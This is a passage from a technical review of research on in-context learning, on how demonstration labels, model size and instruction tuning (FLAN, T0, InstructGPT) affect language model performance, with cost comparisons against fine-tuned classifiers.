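Audio models show a similar pattern. Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Demonstrations Fail*, gave six models that accept sound up to eight solved examples of tasks such as transcribing speech or naming a speaker's emotion. One example raised the share of Phi-4-Multimodal's answers in the required format from 60% to 99%, but examples didn't make the models better at the tasks. Tests with shuffled labels also suggested that the examples supply a format and a set of labels.

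Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels from the examples, but that they did if it includes adjusting to the kind of text, the labels and the format. They added that someone with unlabelled text can attach random labels to it and get nearly few-shot accuracy, provided that the model has already learned the task in pre-training. For a task unlike anything in the pre-training text, they suggested collecting labelled data and fine-tuning.

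### Where correct labels matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averages over datasets hid large effects. They used direct scoring and plain accuracy on 17 classification datasets, and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of demonstrations with correct labels)

The slope β₁ was about 0.31, so going from all correct labels to none would lower the score by about 31 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on individual datasets. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-J scored 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones.

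Label imbalance may explain some of that. The labels in the hate speech data are uneven, so making every label wrong also changes which label is most common in the prompt, and models favour common labels whatever the input. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels in their uneven datasets, the slope fell but remained substantial, at 0.19 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J.

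Their second measure gives the share of the gain from demonstrations that depends on correct labels:

(score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − score with no demonstrations)

If a model scores 80 with correct labels, 75 with random ones and 60 with no demonstrations, the ratio is 5/20, or a quarter.

The datasets on which labels seemed not to matter were mostly ones the models couldn't do, with a slope below 0.1 and accuracy near guessing, which confirms the worry about Min and colleagues' averages. Correct labels also mattered less with channel scoring, calibration, and templates that described the task in more detail, and they mattered more when the prompt contained more examples. Both groups therefore reported real effects, and much of their disagreement comes from their choice of scoring method and datasets.

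### Reversed labels and model size

If the labels in the examples are random, a model can't learn from them how inputs and labels are paired. Reversed labels are consistent, so a model that follows them should score far below chance when graded against the correct labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested reversed labels on six two-way classification tasks, with 16 demonstrations per label.

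Small models mostly ignored the reversed labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so text-davinci-002 followed the demonstrations most of the time. The largest version of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, also fell well below chance. The original GPT-3 fell only to about 50%, so the demonstrations disrupted its usual answers without teaching it the opposite ones. This fits Min and colleagues' results, since GPT-3 was the largest model they tested.

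Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". This greatly reduced the accuracy of small models but had little effect on the largest. On RTE, the inference dataset, PaLM performed at chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above chance with 540 billion.

Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained on instructions, learned the labels "foo" and "bar" better than PaLM did, with a gain of 9.6 points for the smallest size. But no size of Flan-PaLM followed reversed labels often enough to fall below chance accuracy. Instruction training doesn't always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions and did follow reversed labels.

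Small models still score no better than chance. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy for the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B with eight demonstrations. In tasks with three or more labels, each correct label was always replaced with the same wrong one, such as "neutral" for "entailment".

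| Task | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Consistently wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| News topics | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Average of eight datasets | 69.5 | 79.3 | 52.8 |

On film reviews, a model that followed the wrong labels perfectly would have scored below 10%. These prompts also contained an instruction to classify the sentiment, which conflicted with the wrong labels. On duplicate questions, by contrast, wrong labels raised accuracy by 31 points over no demonstrations, which is hard to explain unless the examples mainly showed the model what kind of task it had. The study's main measure, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its reversal, which is impossible.

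### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) named the two abilities in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In task recognition, a model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and labels and applies what it learned in pre-training. In task learning, it learns a new link between inputs and labels from the example pairs.

They measured recognition with random labels and learning with numbers, letters or symbols in place of the labels. Models tended to associate some of these substitutes with particular labels, such as "0" with negative, so the researchers reassigned the substitutes for every prompt. They also removed all wording that described the task. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets.

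Accuracy with random labels stayed nearly flat as models grew or received more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 could recognize the task, beating guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. Accuracy with symbols, however, rose steeply. Small models did worse with symbols than with random labels, and adding examples helped them little, but the largest models did better with symbols once they had more than 16 examples. With 16 examples, the full GPT-3 and the largest OPT were as accurate with symbols as with correct, meaningful labels. Accuracy with symbols improved much more slowly on natural language inference, which is harder than sentiment classification.

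This answers Brown and colleagues' question for classification tasks. Models both recognize tasks they learned in training and learn from the examples in the prompt, and large models do much more of the learning. This also explains why Min and colleagues, who tested mainly models of up to 13 billion parameters, found so little learning from examples.

However, the evidence that models learn from the examples is weaker than the word "learning" suggests. In a two-way sentiment task, a model that already recognises sentiment only has to work out which symbol stands for "positive". Pan and colleagues acknowledged that such a model might be matching the examples to concepts from pre-training, which would be an advanced form of recognition. Wei and colleagues provided stronger evidence by testing linear classification, in which the label depends on which side of a boundary a set of numbers falls.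 Large models could do this with "foo" and "bar" as labels, although the task has no familiar meaning to recognise.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

An influential theory treats in-context learning as essentially a form of recognition. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the structure of pre-training text. A Wikipedia biography, for example, typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out from the earlier sentences what kind of document it is reading. The paper calls this hidden property the concept.

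A few-shot prompt can be read in the same way. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the words "Marie Curie was" should lead to "Polish", because the first two lines suggest the concept of names followed by nationalities. In general,

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts. This is Bayesian inference, in which each new example shifts probability towards the concepts that fit it. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the probability of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. The proof has to deal with the fact that prompts don't resemble ordinary documents, since no biography jumps from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi. It works if each example gives more information about the concept than this oddity takes away. Long inputs help too, because the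 inputs alone are evidence about the concept.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows what the theory predicts for wrong labels. Suppose a model considers ordinary sentiment, where 90% of labels are right, and reversed sentiment, where 90% are wrong. Suppose also that pre-training has made the ordinary task a million times more probable.

- **Random labels.** Of 16 labels, eight are right and eight are wrong. Each right one multiplies the odds for the ordinary task by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each wrong one divides them by 9. The odds stay at a million to one, so the model goes on answering correctly.
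- **Reversed labels.** Six of them multiply the odds for reversed sentiment by 9⁶, or about 531,000, which isn't quite enough. After the seventh, reversed sentiment is almost five times more probable than the ordinary task, and the model changes its answers.

The theory can accommodate both Min and colleagues' results and the reversals in large models, partly because the initial odds are adjustable. If pre-training gave reversed sentiment no probability, no number of examples would make the model adopt it. Xie and colleagues assumed that pre-training included the prompt's task.

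The random labels also fit the hypothesis that labels are coin tosses. With the numbers above, the 16 labels are about 3,500 times more likely under that hypothesis than under ordinary sentiment, and 32 random labels are about 12 million times more likely. A Bayesian learner would eventually start guessing, and its accuracy would fall, unless it initially thought coin-toss labels extremely unlikely. Pan and colleagues saw no such decline in accuracy.

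The theory also does not explain the effect of network size, as Xie and colleagues noted. When they trained networks on artificial documents with hidden concepts, larger networks learned better from prompts even though they were no better at predicting the training text.

Direct tests of whether models are Bayesian have given conflicting results. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from the same year on both sides. Falck and colleagues found that language models violate the martingale property, which roughly means that a Bayesian learner's forecasts shouldn't drift in a predictable direction as it reads examples drawn from those forecasts. But Dalal and Misra argued that in-context learning is consistent with Bayesian learning.

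Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, extended the theory to instructions that pre-training never paired with the intended task. One of their examples is "revert", which means "reply" in Indian English but "undo" in most computer code. Under assumptions about how a model handles text it has never seen, they showed that a single odd instruction adds a fixed amount of misleading evidence, while every demonstration adds more evidence for the right task, so enough demonstrations outweigh the instruction. Similarly, Webson and Pavlick observed in 2021 that 16 labelled examples largely cancelled an instruction to do something else. A model still can't infer a task that was itself missing from pre-training in this way, but it may be able to complete the task as a series of familiar steps.

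### Labels that override meaning

Random labels do only mild damage, partly because every label still appears in the prompt. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave all eight demonstrations the same label. In the main task, a model reads a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and answers "dog" or "cat". When every demonstration said "cat", six base models with up to 8 billion parameters got between 0% and 12% of the dog descriptions right. They scored between 51% and 86% with a balanced mixture of labels. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were.

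This is an extreme form of the bias towards common labels that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. Bayesian inference would also predict it, as Liu accepts, because eight identical labels are strong evidence that the answer is always "cat".

Liu's argument against the Bayesian theory relies on another test, which drew labels from five nonsense words: "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should learn nothing from varied nonsense labels and so fall back on the sensible answer. That seems too quick, because the labels do show that answers in this prompt come from a short list of odd words, and a learner that inferred only this would behave as the models did. The experiment is better evidence of how strongly demonstrations fix the set of answers, which Min and colleagues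 had also found important.

The correct answer was still present inside the network. Liu read the prediction at each layer of a small Llama model. In the middle layers it was almost always right, even when all the demonstrations had the wrong label, but the upper layers then replaced it with the demonstrated label. In another small model, Pythia-1B, Liu copied the activations of three layers from a run with correct labels into a run with identical wrong labels. This restored 98% of the lost probability of "dog".

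### Recognition and learning inside the network

Other researchers have looked for separate parts of a network that do the recognising and the learning, mainly among attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A model with 8 billion parameters has about a thousand of these heads.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, scored each head by its output vector a at the point where the model answers. Every label y has a vector w_y that the network uses to compute that label's probability. A head scores highly for recognition if a large part of a lies in the space spanned by the label vectors, so that it pushes the answer towards the labels in general. Its learning score measures how far it favours the correct label y* over the others:

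average over wrong labels y′ of a · (w_y* − w_y′), divided by the recognition score

The researchers then disabled the top 3% of heads of each kind and averaged the results over seven datasets. Without the top recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the top learning heads, accuracy dropped by about 30 points, but most answers were still valid labels. The researchers also scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts so that the model could learn nothing from the pairs. Disabling the learning heads then made almost no difference.

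The experiment gives good evidence that some attention heads identify the set of possible answers and others pick one from it. It is less clear that the second step should be called "learning". The heads that pick the answer attended mainly to the new input and much less to the demonstrations, so they may be applying what the model learned about sentiment or inference in pre-training. Under Pan and colleagues' definition, that would count as recognition.

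The two abilities may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) followed both through pre-training and found that they compete, and that models with stronger competition were worse at in-context learning.

Min and colleagues had guessed that instructions and demonstrations play largely the same role, each prompting a model to use an ability it already has. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* A model can learn that it should name capital cities from "Japan, Tokyo" and "Chile, Santiago", or from an instruction to map a country to its capital. For each kind of prompt, the team found the 20 attention heads that contributed most to the task and added up their average outputs. Adding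 the resulting function vector to the model's activations can make it perform the task even without demonstrations or an instruction.

The models used mostly different heads for the two kinds of prompt. The two sets shared 7 of the top 20 heads in models with 3 billion parameters and only 4 in models with 8 billion. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, but in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit came from adding a larger vector.

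Vectors from demonstrations worked in both base and instruction-trained models, but vectors from instructions were much more effective in models that had been through further training. The researchers could also steer a base model with an instruction vector taken from the trained version of that model.

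## T0 and FLAN: training models to follow instructions

The further training that made instruction vectors effective is a kind of fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' survey of prompting appeared in July 2021, and by October two groups had each fine-tuned a language model on dozens of labelled datasets rewritten as instructions. One group was at Google, and the other was BigScience, an open research project with about 600 members. Engineers had fine-tuned BERT separately for each task they wanted it to do. These groups instead used instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can be used for others.

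Researchers trained models to follow instructions because a base model continues text instead of responding to requests. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) gave Google's base model the sentence "The dog runs." and asked it to translate the sentence into French. The model wrote "The dog runs after the cat". It scored close to zero with such requests on most tasks that involved writing text. The researchers contrasted three ways of writing an inference question, shown here with an invented pair of sentences.

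| Written for | Prompt |
|---|---|
| T5, after fine-tuning on this dataset | cb hypothesis: The shop was open at one. premise: The shop closed at noon. |
| GPT-3, a base model | The shop closed at noon. question: The shop was open at one. true, false, or neither? answer: |
| A model trained on instructions | Premise: The shop closed at noon. Hypothesis: The shop was open at one. Does the premise entail the hypothesis? |

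The "cb" in the first prompt is only the dataset's name, which doesn't help a model that hasn't trained on that dataset. The second prompt imitates a quiz page, so the answer is a natural continuation. The third is roughly what someone would write to another person.

### Instructions written for people

The earliest of the three main projects came out in April 2021, before the survey. Researchers often produce datasets by paying online workers to follow written instructions. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected the instructions used to create nine datasets and split them into 61 small tasks, such as writing a question about a passage or inventing a wrong answer to a question. They called the collection Natural Instructions. A typical entry defines the task, lists things to avoid, and gives about five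 good examples and two bad ones.

They fine-tuned a small version of BART, with 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored answers by word overlap with the workers' answers. BART scored 13 without instructions and 32 with them. GPT-3 scored 24 with the same instructions and no fine-tuning. Copies of BART trained on each test task's own labelled data averaged 66.

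BART's win over GPT-3, a model more than 1,000 times its size, doesn't hold up well. When the researchers left the bad examples out of the instructions, GPT-3's score rose to 44 and BART's to 35. On question-writing tasks, GPT-3 scored 33 and BART 17 when BART had trained on no tasks of that kind. The researchers had also cut off GPT-3's answers at 16 tokens, which is short for a question.

The comparisons within BART are more solid. With instructions, its score on new tasks rose as it trained on more tasks, but without them extra tasks made no real difference. The most useful part of the instructions depended on the task. On classification, adding a definition to a one-sentence prompt raised the score from 7 to 50, while adding good examples raised it only to 14. On question-writing, the definition raised it from 27 to 35, and the examples raised it to 53.

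### Holding out whole kinds of task

FLAN started as a base model with 137 billion parameters, which was then trained to follow instructions. A model trained on one set of film reviews will probably do well on another, so testing it on similar data doesn't show whether it can follow a new instruction. Wei and colleagues therefore sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups, such as translation, sentiment and inference, and trained a separate copy of the model for each kind of task they tested. To test inference, they trained only on the other groups and also left out paraphrase datasets, because judging a paraphrase is so similar to judging inference. They wrote ten templates by hand for every dataset, and up to three of these reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review with a given sentiment.

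*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) describes T0, BigScience's 11-billion-parameter model. The team started from the version of T5 that Lester and colleagues had trained further on continuing text. They trained it on 39 datasets and held out four kinds of task: inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the right ending for a passage, and judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Two later versions, T0+ and T0++, were trained on 49 and 55 datasets.

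The T0 team collected templates through a public call, which drew 36 contributors from eight countries. A template had to be grammatical and make sense to an English speaker who had never seen the task. Otherwise the organisers encouraged variety, and the training datasets had about eight templates each.

### One dataset, from labels to answers

Quora Question Pairs, one of the datasets in T0's training, contains pairs of questions from the website Quora. Each record has two questions and a number, 1 if they ask the same thing and 0 if they don't. Take the invented pair "How do I learn to swim?" and "What is the best way to learn swimming?", with the label 1. BERT's users would have trained a new output layer to produce the 1. BigScience's contributors turned the record into several different training examples instead:

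| What the template asks | Text for label 1 | Text for label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Are the two questions asking the same thing? | yes | no |
| Pick one: are these questions "duplicates" or "not duplicates"? | duplicates | not duplicates |
| I'm an administrator on Quora and can merge posts that ask the same thing. Can I merge these two? | yes | no |

Training raises the probability of the answer text given the filled-in template. It works the same way for every dataset, so the model needs no new layers.

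The test uses a dataset from a held-out group, such as RTE. Its records contain two texts and a number, but here 0 means that the second text follows from the first. The number 0 therefore means "no" in the Quora data and "yes" in RTE. Written as words, the answers keep the same meaning in both. For the shop sentences, one of the RTE templates gives:

Suppose The shop closed at noon. Can we infer that "The shop was open at one."? Yes or no?

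The program computes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as continuations and picks the more probable one, as Brown and colleagues had done with GPT-3. T0's training included no natural language inference datasets, though it did include thousands of other yes-or-no questions.

Wei and colleagues made one change to this step, ending FLAN's classification prompts with a list of the permitted answers in both training and testing so that the model learns to choose from it. Without the list, a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, which is the competition between wordings that Holtzman and colleagues described.

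### Scores against GPT-3

The table gives zero-shot accuracy on tasks that neither FLAN nor T0 had trained on. The figures for FLAN, T0 and the untrained T5 are averages over all templates, and the other two columns use GPT-3's own style of prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | FLAN's base model | FLAN | T5 before training | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 63.5 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 53.0 | 80.8 |
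| CB (inference) | 46.4 | 42.9 | 64.1 | 34.3 | 70.1 |
| ANLI, round 3 (inference) | 34.5 | 39.3 | 47.0 | 33.8 | 41.3 |
| StoryCloze (endings of stories) | 83.2 | 79.5 | 92.2 | 48.2 | 92.4 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 70.2 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 50.7 | 59.9 |

The gains are large on inference, where GPT-3 had done badly. On round 3 of ANLI, FLAN with no demonstrations beat the 40.2% that GPT-3 scored with 50. FLAN also beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, but that count uses whichever template did best on labelled development data, which Perez and colleagues would not have called zero-shot. T0, a model 16 times smaller than GPT-3, matched or beat it on 9 of 11 datasets without selecting templates.

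Both models did worse than GPT-3 on Winogrande and on HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a passage. Wei and colleagues suggested that instructions are redundant when a task already looks like ordinary text prediction. Sanh and colleagues tested this by removing the instructions from T0's prompts. The model's median score rose from 33.7% to 57.9% on HellaSwag but hardly changed on Winogrande.

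T0 was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt than GPT-3. Sanh and colleagues ran GPT-3 on RTE with the same ten prompts they had used for T0. The prompt copied from the GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%, below the published 63.5%, and the other nine had a median of 53.0%, close to chance. FLAN's accuracy still varied a lot between templates on some datasets, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points on CB.

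Neither model matched the accuracy of task-specific fine-tuning. T5 had scored 92.5% on RTE and 93.6% on CB after training on those datasets, and Sanh and colleagues wrote that T0 was "still significantly behind" models fine-tuned in the traditional way.

### What the instructions contribute

To check whether FLAN improved just from practising many tasks, Wei and colleagues trained two more models on the same data. One saw only inputs and outputs, and the other saw the dataset's name before each input. They tested all three with instructions on four held-out groups of tasks, and FLAN averaged 55.2, the model with dataset names 46.6, and the model with bare inputs 37.3. Training on instructions helps a model respond to new ones, although T0++ still judged inference when Webson and Pavlick's prompts asked about grammar.

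The two groups disagreed about how much the instructions need to vary. In FLAN's experiments, training on more datasets improved the average score on held-out groups by almost 10%, but going from one template per dataset to ten made little difference. Sanh and colleagues found that T0 did better on most held-out datasets when trained on more templates. They thought the results might have differed because their contributors' templates were longer and more inventive than FLAN's.

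### Smaller models

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of five sizes. Instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered it at 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity, while a large one has room left to learn to follow instructions in general.

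T0 doesn't fit that account, since it has only 11 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter version also benefited. The smaller T0 scored 64.6% on RTE and 84.0% on StoryCloze, where even the 11-billion-parameter T5 had been near chance before the training, but it stayed at chance on ANLI. Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations for the disagreement: their templates were more varied, and T5 had been pre-trained to fill in missing text.

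The baselines also differ. Wei and colleagues gave their baseline, the model before instruction tuning, prompts in GPT-3's style, which suit a model that continues text, while Sanh and colleagues gave theirs the same instructions as T0. Some of T0's gain may therefore come from learning to answer a request, an ability FLAN's baseline didn't need. The harm to small models was not a lasting obstacle, since developers now routinely train models with under a billion parameters to follow instructions. However, the smallest Qwen3.5 model's result in the contrary-instruction test shows that such models may follow only familiar instructions.

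### InstructGPT: training on what people prefer

FLAN and T0 were trained on datasets that researchers had built for testing. OpenAI had records of its customers' prompts, few of which resembled the examples in those datasets. In one sample, customers asked the model to write something in 46% of prompts, to suggest ideas in 11% and to classify a text in only 3.5%. An open-ended request, such as one for a short story about a bear, has no list of correct answers.

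Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, therefore trained GPT-3 on people's judgements. They called the result InstructGPT and built it in three stages:

1. **Demonstrations.** About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **A reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses that the models had written. A separate model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings by giving each response a score.
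3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from the first stage wrote responses to about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more probable. This stage needed no new human labels.

For each pair of responses to a prompt x, the quantity that the second stage minimises is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response the contractor preferred, y_l is the other one, r is the reward model's score, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores 2 and the other 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, σ(−1) is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the reward model can learn from the rankings alone.

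The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the contractors, and a model that trained against it for long enough could find responses that score well but read badly. The third stage therefore maximises

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model from the first stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from π₀. The training also made the model worse at some standard tests, including SQuAD and French-to-English translation. The researchers reduced the damage by mixing in some ordinary next-word training on the pre-training text.

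The contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The figure was still 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a well-chosen few-shot prompt. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 to look for prompts, and the team used the one that the reward model scored highest. The contractors also preferred the responses of an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3.

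Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the full GPT-3 on about a million examples of FLAN's data, and another copy on a similar amount of T0's. These models did only about as well as GPT-3 with the well-chosen prompt, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to them 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. The comparison favours InstructGPT because the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts, though they were also closer to what customers wanted. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. Other people might not agree, since the original contractors agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues said that the model had learned the preferences of a specific group.

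### The prompt as a request

At the start of the project, OpenAI's researchers had few instructions to train on. Customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, presumably because they had learned that it responded better to text it could continue, so the contractors had to write the first ones.

ChatGPT made instructions the normal kind of prompt. OpenAI released it in November 2022, after training it in much the same way as InstructGPT but with conversations among the demonstrations. To get a summary from GPT-2, a user had to know to put "TL;DR:" after the article, whereas a ChatGPT user could paste in the article, ask for a summary and then ask for a shorter one.

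The model still predicts the next token. The program behind a chat window puts markers around each message to show who wrote it, joins the messages into one text and has the model continue where its reply should begin. In the survey's terms, this is a prefix prompt with a template that the user never sees. Training has changed the model's weights so that a helpful reply is the most probable continuation of a request. With a base model, the user had to word the prompt so that a helpful reply was likely to follow.

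### Answer words and demonstrations afterwards

Answer mapping, the subject of much research in 2020 and 2021, lost most of its importance for ordinary users. They can tell a model trained on instructions which labels to choose from, and it writes one of them. Developers who need an answer that a program can read often ask for a structured format, such as a form with a field that accepts only "positive" or "negative". Some systems enforce the format by blocking any token that would break it. Someone still has to choose and define the labels, but can now do so in the instruction, where the model can use them.

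Comparing the probabilities of answer words is now mainly a research method, as in System1-Arena and TabSHAP. Unlike a written answer, it shows how confident the model is, but it requires the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

Demonstrations became optional, though they can still help. Wei and colleagues added up to 16 of them to FLAN's prompts, which improved average performance on every group of tasks. The gains were largest on tasks whose answers are long or have an unusual form. On one test of turning data into sentences, the word-overlap score rose from 44.8 to 59.1. Demonstrations also made the choice of template matter less. On CB, average accuracy rose from 64.1% to 82.6%, and the standard deviation between templates fell from 14.7 points to 4.4. But on ANLI's third round, accuracy fell from 47.0% to 42.8%.

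### From written-out steps to reasoning models

In early 2022, researchers found a new use for demonstrations. An ordinary demonstration for a word problem contains a question and its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put the working in between. This is an invented example of the two kinds:

| Question | Ordinary demonstration | Demonstration with steps |
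|---|---|---|
| A shelf holds 4 boxes of 6 cups. Nine cups break. How many are left? | 15 | 4 boxes of 6 cups make 24 cups. 24 − 9 = 15. The answer is 15. |

After seeing a few demonstrations with worked steps, the model writes steps for the new question too. Each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so it doesn't have to produce the final answer in one go. With eight such demonstrations, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM set a record on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and beat a fine-tuned GPT-3 that had a second model to check its answers. The method worked on arithmetic, common-sense questions and puzzles with symbols, but only in sufficiently large models.

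Models soon turned out not to need demonstrations to write out their reasoning either. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), adding an instruction as simple as "Let's think step by step" is enough. At that point, users still had to know about chain-of-thought prompting to use it.

Developers then trained models to reason step by step. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, had learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before it answered. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of a similar method. A model writes out its reasoning and a final answer to a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful chains of reasoning more likely. The reward depends on this check, whereas InstructGPT's reward came from a model of human preferences.

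Users of such a reasoning model don't need to ask for steps, and many services have a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. The gains extend beyond mathematics, since reasoning also helped Qwen3 235B follow instructions that go against a model's usual behavior.

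## Prompted and fine-tuned models compared on the same tasks

A company that wants to sort customer messages into categories can now write an instruction for a large model or fine-tune a small one on labelled messages. Several research groups have compared these approaches on the same test sets. Small fine-tuned models still often score higher when the task is to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they cost far less per text. Prompting has replaced fine-tuning more on tasks that have no labelled dataset or change too often to justify creating one.

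### Sorting texts into categories

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares three fine-tuned models, BERT and its variants RoBERTa and DistilBERT, with two prompted models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompts listed the labels, with or without demonstrations. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of a category's members that a model finds with the share of its guesses for that category that are right. Costs are in US dollars per million texts at January 2026 prices.

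| Dataset | Labelled training examples | Best fine-tuned score | Best prompted score | Cost, fine-tuned | Cost, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (whole film reviews, two labels) | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 | 12–33 | 843–2,120 |
| SST-2 (phrases from reviews, two labels) | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 5–8 | 192–600 |
| AG News (four topics) | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 | 6–10 | 276–1,272 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 7–11 | 463–2,702 |

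Classifying a film review cost at most 0.0033 cents with a fine-tuned model and at least 0.084 cents with a prompted one. These costs exclude labelling and training, and assume the server running the fine-tuned model is always busy.

The models differed much less in score than in cost. Claude scored highest on whole film reviews, and the fine-tuned models had a clear lead only on news topics. The two groups tied on SST-2, but that result probably overstates how well the fine-tuned models did. The dataset's training set contains many fragments of the same sentences, and Valdes Gonzalez seems to have drawn the test phrases from it, so the fine-tuned models may have trained on parts of the test sentences. On SST-2 the fine-tuned models typically answered in about a tenth of a second, several times faster than the prompted ones, but on whole reviews GPT-4o was faster than RoBERTa.

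Few organisations have 25,000 labelled examples. In *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, a team with 1,691 examples sorted claims that dispute climate science into a detailed three-level scheme. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with no demonstrations scored highest on every measure, but it cost about ten times as much as the team's fine-tuned models. The team considered this too expensive for even a moderately large collection. Using the labelled examples as demonstrations made the prompted results worse, although the same examples worked well for fine-tuning.

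A medical task with a modest amount of data gave the opposite result. *StudyTypeTeller* tested how well models sort biomedical studies into 14 types, such as drug trials in people or experiments on animals, with between 54 and 858 examples of each type. The best model was a fine-tuned SciBERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on scientific papers. It scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1 and beat both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overall, though GPT-4 did better on three types. Both kinds of model were almost perfect when they only had to separate animal studies from the rest. The prompted models fell behind when there were many categories and the boundaries between them depended on the researchers' own definitions.

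### Relations between names in a text

Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, tested newer models on relation extraction. In this task, a model reads a sentence with two marked names and states how they are related, for example that a person works for a company. The table gives average F1 over seven datasets of news, web text and encyclopaedia articles.

| Model | Method | Average F1 |
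|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | fine-tuned | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | fine-tuned | 0.828 |
| RoBERTa-base, 0.125 billion | fine-tuned | 0.826 |
| GPT-5.4 | prompted, no demonstrations | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | prompted, no demonstrations | 0.662 |

The datasets have between 1,283 and 150,000 training examples each. Training the half-billion-parameter model took about 16 hours on one consumer graphics card.

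The comparison put the large models at a disadvantage. Their prompts listed the permitted labels but gave no examples of how the annotators had used them, and GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first. An answer counted as wrong unless it matched a label exactly. Demonstrations don't explain the gap, because a Llama model trained and tested without them still averaged 0.821. But a longer prompt that explained each label might have narrowed the gap, and Christou and Tsoumakas warn against concluding that small models are intrinsically stronger.

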